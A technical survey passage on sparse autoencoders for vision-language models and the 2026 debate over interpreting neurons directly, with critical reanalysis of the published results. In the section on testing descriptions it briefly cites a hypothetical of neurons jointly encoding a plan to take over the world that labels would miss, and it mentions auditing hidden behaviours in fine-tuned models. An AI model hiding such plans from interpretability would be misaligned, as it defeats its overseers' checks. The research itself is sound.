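In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which is built on Llama 3 8B. They used the TopK design and auxiliary loss that Gao's group had developed for text. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 256 active on each token, and doubling its width did not lower the loss. They trained the SAE on the roughly 779,000 examples used to train LLaVA-NeXT to answer questions about pictures.

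The architecture therefore carried over without changes. The group chose a sparsity setting of 256 to match earlier work on text, but did not test whether image tokens need more or fewer active latents than words.

The researchers labelled latents from masked pictures, as described earlier, and then checked the labels:

1. The group ran 46,684 pictures through the model, averaged each latent's value over a picture's 576 image tokens, and kept the five pictures with the highest averages.
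2. It masked the other patches and asked a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, for a label. The larger model could decline to answer.
3. To check a label, the group shortened it to a phrase such as "train tracks", had an image-segmentation system outline everything that matched the phrase, and compared the outline with the patches where the latent fired.

The comparison used intersection over union (IoU), the area covered by both regions divided by the area covered by either. The average IoU over a sample of 5,000 latents was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen pictures. Random pictures are a weak baseline because few of them contain the labelled thing. Latents for materials scored highest, at 0.39, and latents for colours scored lowest, at 0.10. GPT-4o judged 89 per cent of a sample of labels correct, while human experts who checked a smaller sample accepted 75 per cent.

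Step 1 averages a latent's activation over all the image tokens, which favours pictures in which the concept fills the frame. If a latent fires only on three patches showing a distant bird, its average is 1/192 of its value on those patches. The five chosen pictures may therefore misrepresent what the latent usually responds to, much as the strongest passages can for a text latent.

### How many latents respond to both pictures and words

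Zhang's evaluation covered only visual labels. Lanza and colleagues labelled the first 5,000 latents of the same dictionary separately for pictures and text. (They give the layer as the 24th, probably because they counted from zero.) The labelling model identified both a visual and a textual concept for 249 latents. They counted a latent as multimodal if its two labels had a cosine similarity above 0.8 under both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model.

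By this test, 132 latents were multimodal, 2,291 were textual and 470 were visual. The rest had no usable label. Multimodal latents made up 4.6 per cent of the labelled ones. The multimodal count depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 223 at 0.7 and falling to 23 at 0.9. Switching to another set of pictures and questions also reduced the count among the first 1,000 latents from 19 to 9. Some latents that fire on the same concept in text and pictures may be missing from the count because the labelling model could not summarise their pictures.

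The text labels were about as good as those for ordinary text dictionaries. They scored 0.78 when a language model used them to identify which sentences contained the latent's concept, compared with 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary and 0.81 for one trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding pictures to the training data does not seem to have made the textual latents worse.

Liao and colleagues tried to make the visual half of a dictionary more coherent, hoping this would make shared latents clearer. They trained TopK SAEs with 114,688 latents and k = 256 on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The images came from the set Zhang's group used for labelling, and another model captioned each in one sentence.

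The structured SAE first divides each picture into 20 regions by grouping patches that lie close together and attend to one another. It then adds two penalties to the usual loss, both based on s, the square root of the number of patches in a given region on which a given latent fires. The first penalty adds up a latent's values of s over all regions and squares the total. If a latent fires on four patches in one region, the penalty is 2² = 4. If it fires on four patches in each of two regions, the penalty is (2 + 2)² = 16, whereas two separate latents with one region each would give a total of only 8. Training therefore favours latents that fire in only one region. The second penalty adds up s over all latents in a region. One latent covering four patches gives 2, while four latents covering one patch each give 4, so training also favours latents that are shared by patches in the same region.

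The structured SAE used about 180 to 215 latents per token instead of 256 and still explained over 99 per cent of the variance, which suggests that 256 was more than this model needed. At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. But the regions in this test came from the same grouping method as those in the training penalties, so the gain partly reflects what the SAE was trained to do. In a separate comparison, the overlap in latents between patches in the same region fell from 0.199 with an ordinary SAE to 0.153, although the second penalty was meant to raise it.

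Liao's group reported how many labelled latents had both a visual and a textual label, and how often the two labels agreed. Multiplying these gives the share of all labelled latents that stand for a related concept in both forms:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE: both labels | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary SAE: labels agree, among these | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
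| **Ordinary SAE: share of all labelled latents** | 22.7% | 25.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| Structured SAE: both labels | 72.1% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 54.9% |
| Structured SAE: labels agree, among these | 33.7% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| **Structured SAE: share of all labelled latents** | 24.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% | 17.5% |

Among latents with both a visual and a text label, the structured SAE raised the rate of agreement at every layer, and Liao and colleagues present this as better alignment between modalities. But fewer latents had both labels, and the share of all latents with matching labels fell at three of the four layers. Many latents became purely visual instead. Having both labels doesn't mean that a latent represents the same concept in both modalities. One latent in the structured SAE fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire".

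Even the ordinary SAE's share is four or five times as high as Lanza's. Much of the difference probably comes from how strictly the researchers compared the labels. Liao's group had a language model score the two labels from 0 to 1 and counted any score above zero, although the scoring instructions give two different breeds of dog 0.5. The group's text also consisted of captions, which mostly name visible things. The measured share of cross-modal latents ranges from a few per cent to a quarter.

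In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained multimodal SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT and found that its image and text representations were quite separate but became more shared in deeper layers. The shares for Qwen2.5-VL, however, show no such rise between layers 5 and 20. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1 per cent of latents in LLaVA 1.5 for pictures of an ImageNet class with the most active 1 per cent for text about the same class. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary, and latents that fire on nearly any input could account for some of the overlap.

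### Choosing training data with latents

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-V*, used cross-modal latents for a practical purpose, selecting the examples on which to train a vision-language model. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 100,000 samples from Obelics, a collection of web pages with pictures and text. The main target models were LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Chameleon-7B. The selection works as follows:

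1. Run a small sample of the training data through the model and record which text tokens and image tokens activate each latent.
2. Pair the latent's strongest text token with its strongest image token, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. The latent's weight is the average cosine similarity of the activations in these pairs.
3. Score every training example by adding up the weights of all the latents it activates.
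4. Train on the examples with the highest scores.

Lou and colleagues report that this method used less than half the data and achieved over 110 per cent of the performance obtained with the full dataset. The method doesn't use labels for the latents, so it could work even if nobody could say what they mean.

However, the score does not isolate a match between picture and text. An example that activates 100 latents with a weight of 0.1 each scores 10, while one that activates 10 latents with a weight of 0.8 each scores 8. The score may therefore largely reflect the number of active latents. Another of the group's experiments partly supports this. The researchers removed three-quarters of the patches from ImageNet pictures and had the model classify the rest. Keeping the patches with the highest cross-modal scores gave an accuracy of nearly 70 per cent, as did keeping the patches with the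 most active latents. Both did far better than keeping random patches.

### Text dictionaries on image tokens

A newly trained dictionary also has to be labelled. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that relabelling the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model. Researchers could skip this work if image tokens already activated the right text latents.

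*SAE-V* tested whether SAEs trained on text can reconstruct multimodal activations. In Chameleon and a related model, Anole, replacing activations with the text-trained SAE's reconstructions did more damage than setting them to zero. On Chameleon, this SAE activated an average of 24,758 latents per token, compared with 50 for an SAE trained on images and text. With that many active latents, the code is no longer sparse and a list of their labels would be useless.

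In LLaVA-NeXT-7B the failure was less severe. The multimodal SAE reconstructed more accurately than the text-trained one, but it also used about twice as many latents per token (192.5 against 94.5), so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from training on images. An SAE trained on Mistral-7B, the language model from which LLaVA-NeXT-7B was made, reconstructed about as well as one trained on text inside LLaVA-NeXT-7B, so the language model's text dictionary evidently remained useful for text after the model was turned into a vision-language model.

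*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) found that image tokens fit a language model's text dictionaries poorly in early layers and began to fit only in deeper ones. The researchers froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model never changed, its text dictionaries stayed valid, and any misfit had to come from the image tokens. To judge the fit, they measured the reconstruction error on image tokens, the number of latents those tokens activated, and how often the labels of the most active latents described the picture.

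Kravets and colleagues repeated the test with the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and got the same result. In the early layers, image tokens activated too many latents and were poorly reconstructed, and alignment appeared only in the last few layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, image tokens activated too many latents and were poorly reconstructed at every layer, alignment never appeared, and the labels rarely matched the picture.

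So late alignment occurs in some language models but not all. Even in Gemma, it limits what a borrowed dictionary can explain, because the model has done most of its processing by the final layers. A researcher who can read image tokens only there misses most of the steps between the image and the answer.

### VISTA: fitting the image tokens to the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues responded with VISTA, a method that trains the projector to produce image tokens that existing text dictionaries can reconstruct.

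1. The frozen vision encoder turns a picture into patch vectors, and the projector turns these into image tokens.
2. The frozen language model processes the image tokens along with the question.
3. At each of the first five layers, a frozen text SAE reconstructs the activation e of every image token.
4. Training adds the reconstruction error to the ordinary loss for predicting the answer:

   L = L_answer + ⅕ Σ ‖SAE(e) − e‖², summed over the five layers and averaged over image tokens

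5. Only the projector's weights change.

The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and the labels from Neuronpedia. Training used 595,000 captioned images, then 665,000 question-and-answer examples.

This loss uses no labels. A projector that turned every patch into the same easily reconstructed vector would bring the second term close to zero, but the language model could not answer questions about the picture, so the first term would be high. To keep both terms low, the vector for a patch showing a dog has to carry information about the dog in directions that the text dictionary covers. The direction the language model already uses for the word "dog" is the obvious candidate, but whether training finds it has to be tested.

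The researchers took the three most active latents at each layer and gave their labels and the picture to a version of Google's Gemini. A layer passed if at least one label described something in the picture. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma 2 2B as the language model, VISTA tripled the average pass rate. The rate reached 63 per cent on ordinary pictures and 58 per cent on sketches, clip art and paintings, although nearly all the training pictures were photographs. VISTA raised the rate in Llama to about the same level. The labels therefore carried over to image tokens once the projector had been trained with VISTA.

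Whether the latents were most active on the right patches depended on the encoder. Among latents whose labels named an object in the picture, tested with Gemma 2 2B, the token with the highest value lay on that object 93 per cent of the time for DINOv2, 70 per cent for I-JEPA, an encoder trained to predict the representation of hidden parts of a picture, and 20 per cent for CLIP. CLIP's training compares whole pictures with whole captions, so it does little to make the encoder keep information about a cat in the patches that show the cat. This complicates work on existing models, many of which use CLIP, and may partly explain why the patches in Zhang's study overlapped so little with the labelled objects.

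### Explaining a model or building a more legible one

VISTA leaves the encoder and the language model unchanged but trains a new projector, and its explanations apply to the model with that projector. Suppose an ordinary projector maps a patch to 2d + r, where d is the text direction for "dog" and r is a unit vector, orthogonal to everything in the dictionary, that describes the texture of the fur. The SAE reconstructs 2d, leaving a squared error of 1. VISTA can remove this error by training the projector to leave out r, and it will do so unless losing the texture makes the answers worse by more than the error removed. The latents then show "dog" with very little error, but in the ordinary model r is still present and may influence the answer.

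The changes in performance confirm that the two models differ. On GQA, which tests questions about objects and their relationships, VISTA raised the score of Llama with DINOv2 from 41.0 to 51.6 but lowered the score of Gemma 2 9B with CLIP from 49.6 to 44.2. VISTA is therefore a way to build a more interpretable model, and the experiments without its extra loss are better evidence of how existing models represent images.

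For a developer who has to train a projector anyway, that may be good enough. The training run took 200 to 290 GPU hours. Qin and colleagues took a similar approach with Sparse CLIP, but changed the encoder instead of the projector. They connected it to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the result with a model built on ordinary CLIP. Making the encoder legible did not lower scores much on these tests. With the sparser of their two encoders, the model scored 41.7 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, compared with 39.6 for the ordinary CLIP model. It scored 70.6 compared with 67.2 on questions about diagrams, and 48.5 compared with 48.9 on reading text in pictures.

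### Steering and the missing baselines

If image tokens use the same directions as words, adding or subtracting a text latent's direction should change the model's description of an image. Kravets's group tested this on 100 photographs. In the first few layers, it either subtracted an object's direction from the patches that contained the object or added the direction of a different object. A language model then scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it succeeded but the description included invented details, and 2 if it succeeded without them.

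The group compared VISTA with the SAEs of Pach's and Lim's groups, which act inside the vision encoder, and with the same edits on an ordinary projector:

| Method | Encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach's SAE, applied to the whole picture | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE, applied to the object's patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text directions, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
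| Text directions, ordinary projector | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Steering with text directions mostly failed when the model used an ordinary projector. The edits were in early layers, where image tokens don't yet fit the text dictionary, so it remains unclear whether the same directions would work in Gemma's later layers.

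VISTA's advantage over the two rival SAEs also depends on the encoder. It beat both comfortably with DINOv2, but with CLIP, which both rivals used, it did worse than either of them and worse than the ordinary projector. The headline gains of 35 per cent for removal and 47 per cent for replacement therefore reflect both the new loss and a better encoder.

In 49 of the 100 photographs, VISTA with DINOv2 removed the object, but the model then described something that was not there. When the researchers subtracted the "cat" direction from a photograph of a cat on a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt with a red scarf. Subtracting a direction leaves the patches in place, so the language model still generates a description from what remains.

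The baselines in the table are all SAE methods, except for the ordinary projector. Kravets and colleagues left out difference in means, citing a finding by Pach's group that SAE directions are better at inserting and removing concepts. Given how SAEs fared against simple methods in AxBench, a direct comparison would have been worthwhile. An even simpler control for removing an object would be to blank out its image patches.

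*Line of Sight* gives another reason to want such comparisons. Without using a dictionary, Rajaram's group found linear directions for many ImageNet classes in LLaVA-NeXT's residual stream and changed the model's output by editing them. They then trained SAEs to find a wider variety of concepts.

Weak evidence suggests that multimodal latents are particularly good for steering. Lanza's group asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person while fixing one latent at about 20 times the average activation. They tried one textual, one visual and one multimodal latent, each with and without a picture. The multimodal latent seemed to change the story most, and the changes were generally larger when the prompt included a picture. With only one latent of each kind, the differences between kinds could easily come from the particular concepts they picked.

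### Describing objects that are not there

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. Diagnosing these errors, called hallucinations, is an obvious use for latents that show what a model has detected. Zhang's group adapted the attribution method from the Kobe Bryant experiment to estimate how much each latent on each image token contributed to a given word in the answer. In case studies, the group traced mistakes to particular latents and corrected the mistakes by steering. These cases show that steering can correct such mistakes, but not how often it works or how often it would spoil a correct answer.

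VISTA offers a larger test, because Kravets and colleagues ran all their models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. They reported precision, the share of "yes" answers that were correct, and recall, the share of present objects that got a "yes". If half of the questions concern absent objects, which fits the reported accuracies, the rate of false alarms follows from these two figures:

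false alarms = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table gives the results of this calculation with an ordinary projector and then with VISTA:

| Encoder | Language model | "Yes" to absent objects | "Yes" to present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma 2 2B | 8% → 18% | 62% → 71% |
| DINOv2 | Gemma 2 9B | 11% → 11% | 79% → 77% |
| DINOv2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 11% | 85% → 79% |
| CLIP | Gemma 2 2B | 11% → 4% | 75% → 62% |
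| CLIP | Gemma 2 9B | 13% → 26% | 80% → 79% |
| CLIP | Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 22% | 77% → 81% |
| I-JEPA | Gemma 2 2B | 35% → 12% | 84% → 59% |
| I-JEPA | Gemma 2 9B | 20% → 25% | 78% → 82% |
| I-JEPA | Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 23% | 84% → 79% |

False alarms fell clearly in four of the nine models and rose in three. All four models with fewer false alarms also missed more objects that were present, so part of the improvement comes from answering "yes" less often. For I-JEPA with Gemma 2 2B, this accounts for the whole improvement. Llama with DINOv2 had the best result, with 21 points fewer false alarms and 6 points more misses. Llama was also the model whose image tokens never came to fit the text dictionary without help. VISTA may have improved Llama's answers by making the image tokens easier for it to use, though one language model is not enough to establish this.

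Sparse CLIP hardly affected hallucination. On POPE, Qin's two sparse encoders scored 82.0 and 80.7, compared with 80.8 for the dense one. In both projects, any effect on hallucination came from changing how the model was trained. A more direct use would be to detect a hallucination when image tokens activate latents for things that aren't in the picture, but Kravets and colleagues leave this to future work.

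### Production models

The language models in these studies have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and all of them can be downloaded. None of the studies examines a production model. The Claude 3 Sonnet examples from Templeton's group come closest, but that work did not measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct image tokens or test whether steering a text latent changes how the model describes an image.

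## The 2026 case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had largely misread the evidence. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron a textbook example. His working hypothesis is now that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

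### The cat-and-car neuron, looked at again

Cammarata now thinks the Inception v1 neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, published by Head Topics, reports that the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. None of these responses could have been predicted from the label "cats and cars", so the new reading does more than redescribe the two known cases. A 30 October revision of the essay reportedly says that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The V reading may therefore be incomplete, and it would be if the neuron responds more to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V elsewhere.

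He also withdraws the circuit that introduced superposition in image models. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination. He now says that nothing in the network reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The late layers of Inception v1 were hard to read, and Cammarata blames the architecture. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with design changes that help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that a network with too few neurons combines unrelated things in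 the same neuron.

That is a fair test of the hypothesis, but it covers only one family of image models and relies on his own judgement of what is interpretable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components. Both results could hold if poor architecture makes neurons messy, since AlexNet is even older than Inception v1.

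### Offshoots

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each meaning led to the next, whereas under superposition a neuron's meanings have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together.

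Some neurons also seem to respond to unrelated kinds of text until somebody decodes it and finds what they have in common. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes the essay's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings and some Bengali. These turned out to be "pr" words too when decoded and translated. Decoding also explained the third base64 latent that Bricken's group found.

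Superposition was never the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken's group had produced them without it, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that lie at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. The dispute is about which cause dominates in real language models, and the older evidence is mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which probed seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, found that early layers represent many features in superposition, through sparse combinations of neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to one higher-level feature.

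The history explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but labeling the neuron "iy" would still misdescribe part of what it does.

### What the percentages count

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which compute

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the input to the MLP, and g and u are two sets of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative inputs and never falls below about −0.28. When the gate g · x is strongly positive, the neuron's value takes the sign of u · x, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

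Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two successes. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81 per cent of neurons would have both poles clean, and many of those would have two meanings.

The figure also depends on the cutoff below which the auditor ignores activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The same problem arose with Claude's Golden Gate latent. When Cammarata examined smaller sets more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against relying too heavily on any single score.

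In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The two counts measure different things. The new one requires only that a neuron have one main meaning. The 2023 project used automated interpretation, so a neuron with an obvious theme could fail because the explainer missed the theme, or because the theme doesn't determine how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

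Zvi makes this objection to comparing the 1.7 per cent with Qwen's 90 per cent. But the GPT-2 XL result is useful because the figures from both years are for the same model. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must therefore come entirely from better tools and a different criterion. Only the remaining 20 points could come from newer models having cleaner neurons, and even that gap compares a figure for neurons with one for poles. Better tools might also improve the labels of SAE latents as much, few of which have passed strict tests of clarity.

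Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He may object because a chain of offshoots can connect concepts that share nothing, since almost any two concepts are related through enough intermediate steps.

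### Descriptions put to the test

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), was published on 10 November and replaced that judgement with measurements. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the prediction loss by 2.9 per cent.

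A neuron therefore affects the rest of the network mostly when it fires strongly, which partly justifies ignoring its weak activations when naming it. But even a small rise in loss can matter, as it did for the GPT-4 dictionary.

Tigges and colleagues identified a neuron's separate jobs by its circuits rather than by whether the texts that activate it seem alike. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare tornado mode.

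AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the group tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's value token by token. In the range of strong activations, the predictions undid 73 per cent of the damage that deleting the neuron had caused, as a share of the most that could be undone.
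- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is easy because a random passage seldom mentions Colorado. Passages about Utah would better test whether the description is too broad. Synthesis confirms that the description identifies what activates the neuron most strongly, though it would miss a separate response to tornadoes. Simulation is the most demanding of the three because it checks the description against the neuron's function in the model, but it covers only strong activations.

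None of them can show that a set of descriptions is complete, which is Nanda's other worry. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Clear labels for both neurons would not reveal such a plan. SAE latents can combine in the same way, so the objection applies to relying on labels for either neurons or latents.

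### What a neuron writes

A neuron adds h·w to the residual stream, where h is the neuron's value and w is a fixed vector. Firing on unrelated inputs might therefore matter less than it seems to, if the neuron makes the same contribution each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November as work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives the example of a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron promotes "John" both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its existing automated description, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its value is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −w.

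Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

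The test behind the 1 per cent figure is different from Cammarata's, not just stricter. A neuron that promotes "John" for two unrelated reasons would pass it but fail a test based on the neuron's inputs. The lens also tends to miss neurons whose output mainly steers attention, so the result is weak evidence about them.

In the study's companion, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. They selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, without training anything or using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAEs also tend to do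 worse than trained classifiers at detection, but unlike neurons, they have to be trained first.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. On 28 November, a group posting on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and found how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the necessary share fell with size. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number of neurons rose nevertheless:

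| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Greater depth explains only part of this increase. Gemma 3's smallest model has 18 layers and its largest has 62, so the number per layer still rises about sixfold, to roughly 4,600.

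Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Even if they do, fully explaining one prediction would still involve more neurons than in a smaller model. Explaining a particular behaviour may involve far fewer than a full explanation would, since most of the 286,000 presumably have nothing to do with it.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8 per cent leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire had left intact. Counting it, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group has not run that check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token it is. It plans a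 separate test of the 90 per cent claim.

### Neurons and latents compared

Earlier comparisons mostly favoured latents over neurons, but they judged the units by how easy they were to describe or how well they separated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two by the size of the circuit needed to explain a behaviour. They used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are", not "is".

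1. They estimated how much each unit contributes to the score difference between the two verbs, using 300 pairs of sentences.
2. They kept the units with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average values.
3. On 40 new pairs, they measured faithfulness, the share of the original score difference that survives. The scale runs from 0, with every unit at its average, to 1, with the model intact.
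4. They also did the reverse, removing the chosen units and keeping the rest. If the circuit is complete, almost none of the difference should remain.

If the intact model gives "are" a 4-point lead, and replacing every unit's activation with its average reduces that lead to 0, a circuit that preserves 3.6 points has a faithfulness of 0.9.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, so neurons were as sparse a basis as the Llama Scope dictionaries. Two changes closed the gap that earlier studies had seen between neurons and SAE latents. First, Arora and colleagues built circuits from the neurons themselves. The earlier studies had used the MLP's output, which has the same arbitrary coordinates as the residual stream and produced circuits about 100 times as large. Second, they estimated contributions with a more accurate method. With the older method, SAE latents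 still had a small advantage. They also found a neuron circuit for questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the kind of question Anthropic had studied with cross-layer transcoders. Small sets of neurons carried out the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

This is the closest thing to a like-for-like test, but it covers causal use, not how well people can name the units. Running Goodfire's detection and simulation tests on neurons and latents from the same layer would compare that too.

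Transcoders allow a more direct comparison because they are trained to imitate the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that close to half of the latents active in late layers follow a single neuron in what they read, what they write and when they fire. The remaining latents represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron writes, but they vary with the training seed and do not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input, so they are less securely tied to the MLP's computation.

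Groups of neurons are an alternative to both single neurons and a trained dictionary. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposed MLP activations into groups of neurons that act together. The groups matched SAEs on interpretability and steered better than both SAEs and difference in means. Broad concepts and their narrower versions shared neurons, which suggests that feature splitting sometimes reflects how the model builds specific concepts from general ones rather than an artefact of SAE training.

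### The residual stream has no neurons

Most SAEs in use, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, describe the residual stream, which has no neurons to read. Readable MLP neurons would not make the residual stream readable, and might even imply that it is in superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, each of which writes its own vector into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Many of these vectors may be near-duplicates, but unless they reduce to 1,600 or fewer distinct directions, they cannot all be at right angles to one another. This is superposition as Elhage's group defined it, and it can occur even if every neuron represents a single feature.

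A researcher could try to explain a residual-stream activation by listing the neurons that contributed to it. For a late layer of the largest Gemma 3 model, the list would include thousands of neurons from each earlier layer. The researcher would also have to account for the attention blocks, which have no such neurons and bring in information from other tokens. Gemma Scope 2 describes the same activation with 10 to 150 latents.

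The short list reduces accuracy. Replacing the residual stream at a single middle or late layer of GPT-2 small with one of Bloom's reconstructions raised the loss by roughly 4 or 5 per cent, while Goodfire's removal of weak expert neurons throughout a much larger model raised it by 2.9 per cent. The models and texts differ too much for a precise comparison, but a dictionary's shorter description clearly leaves information out.

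In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, forecasts separate tools for separate parts of the model rather than neurons replacing everything else. He regards MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects attention to need a method that decomposes its weights and the residual stream to need one that finds multidimensional subspaces. If he is right, neurons are most likely to replace transcoders and SAEs on MLP activations, while residual-stream SAEs are more likely to give way to a better kind of dictionary.
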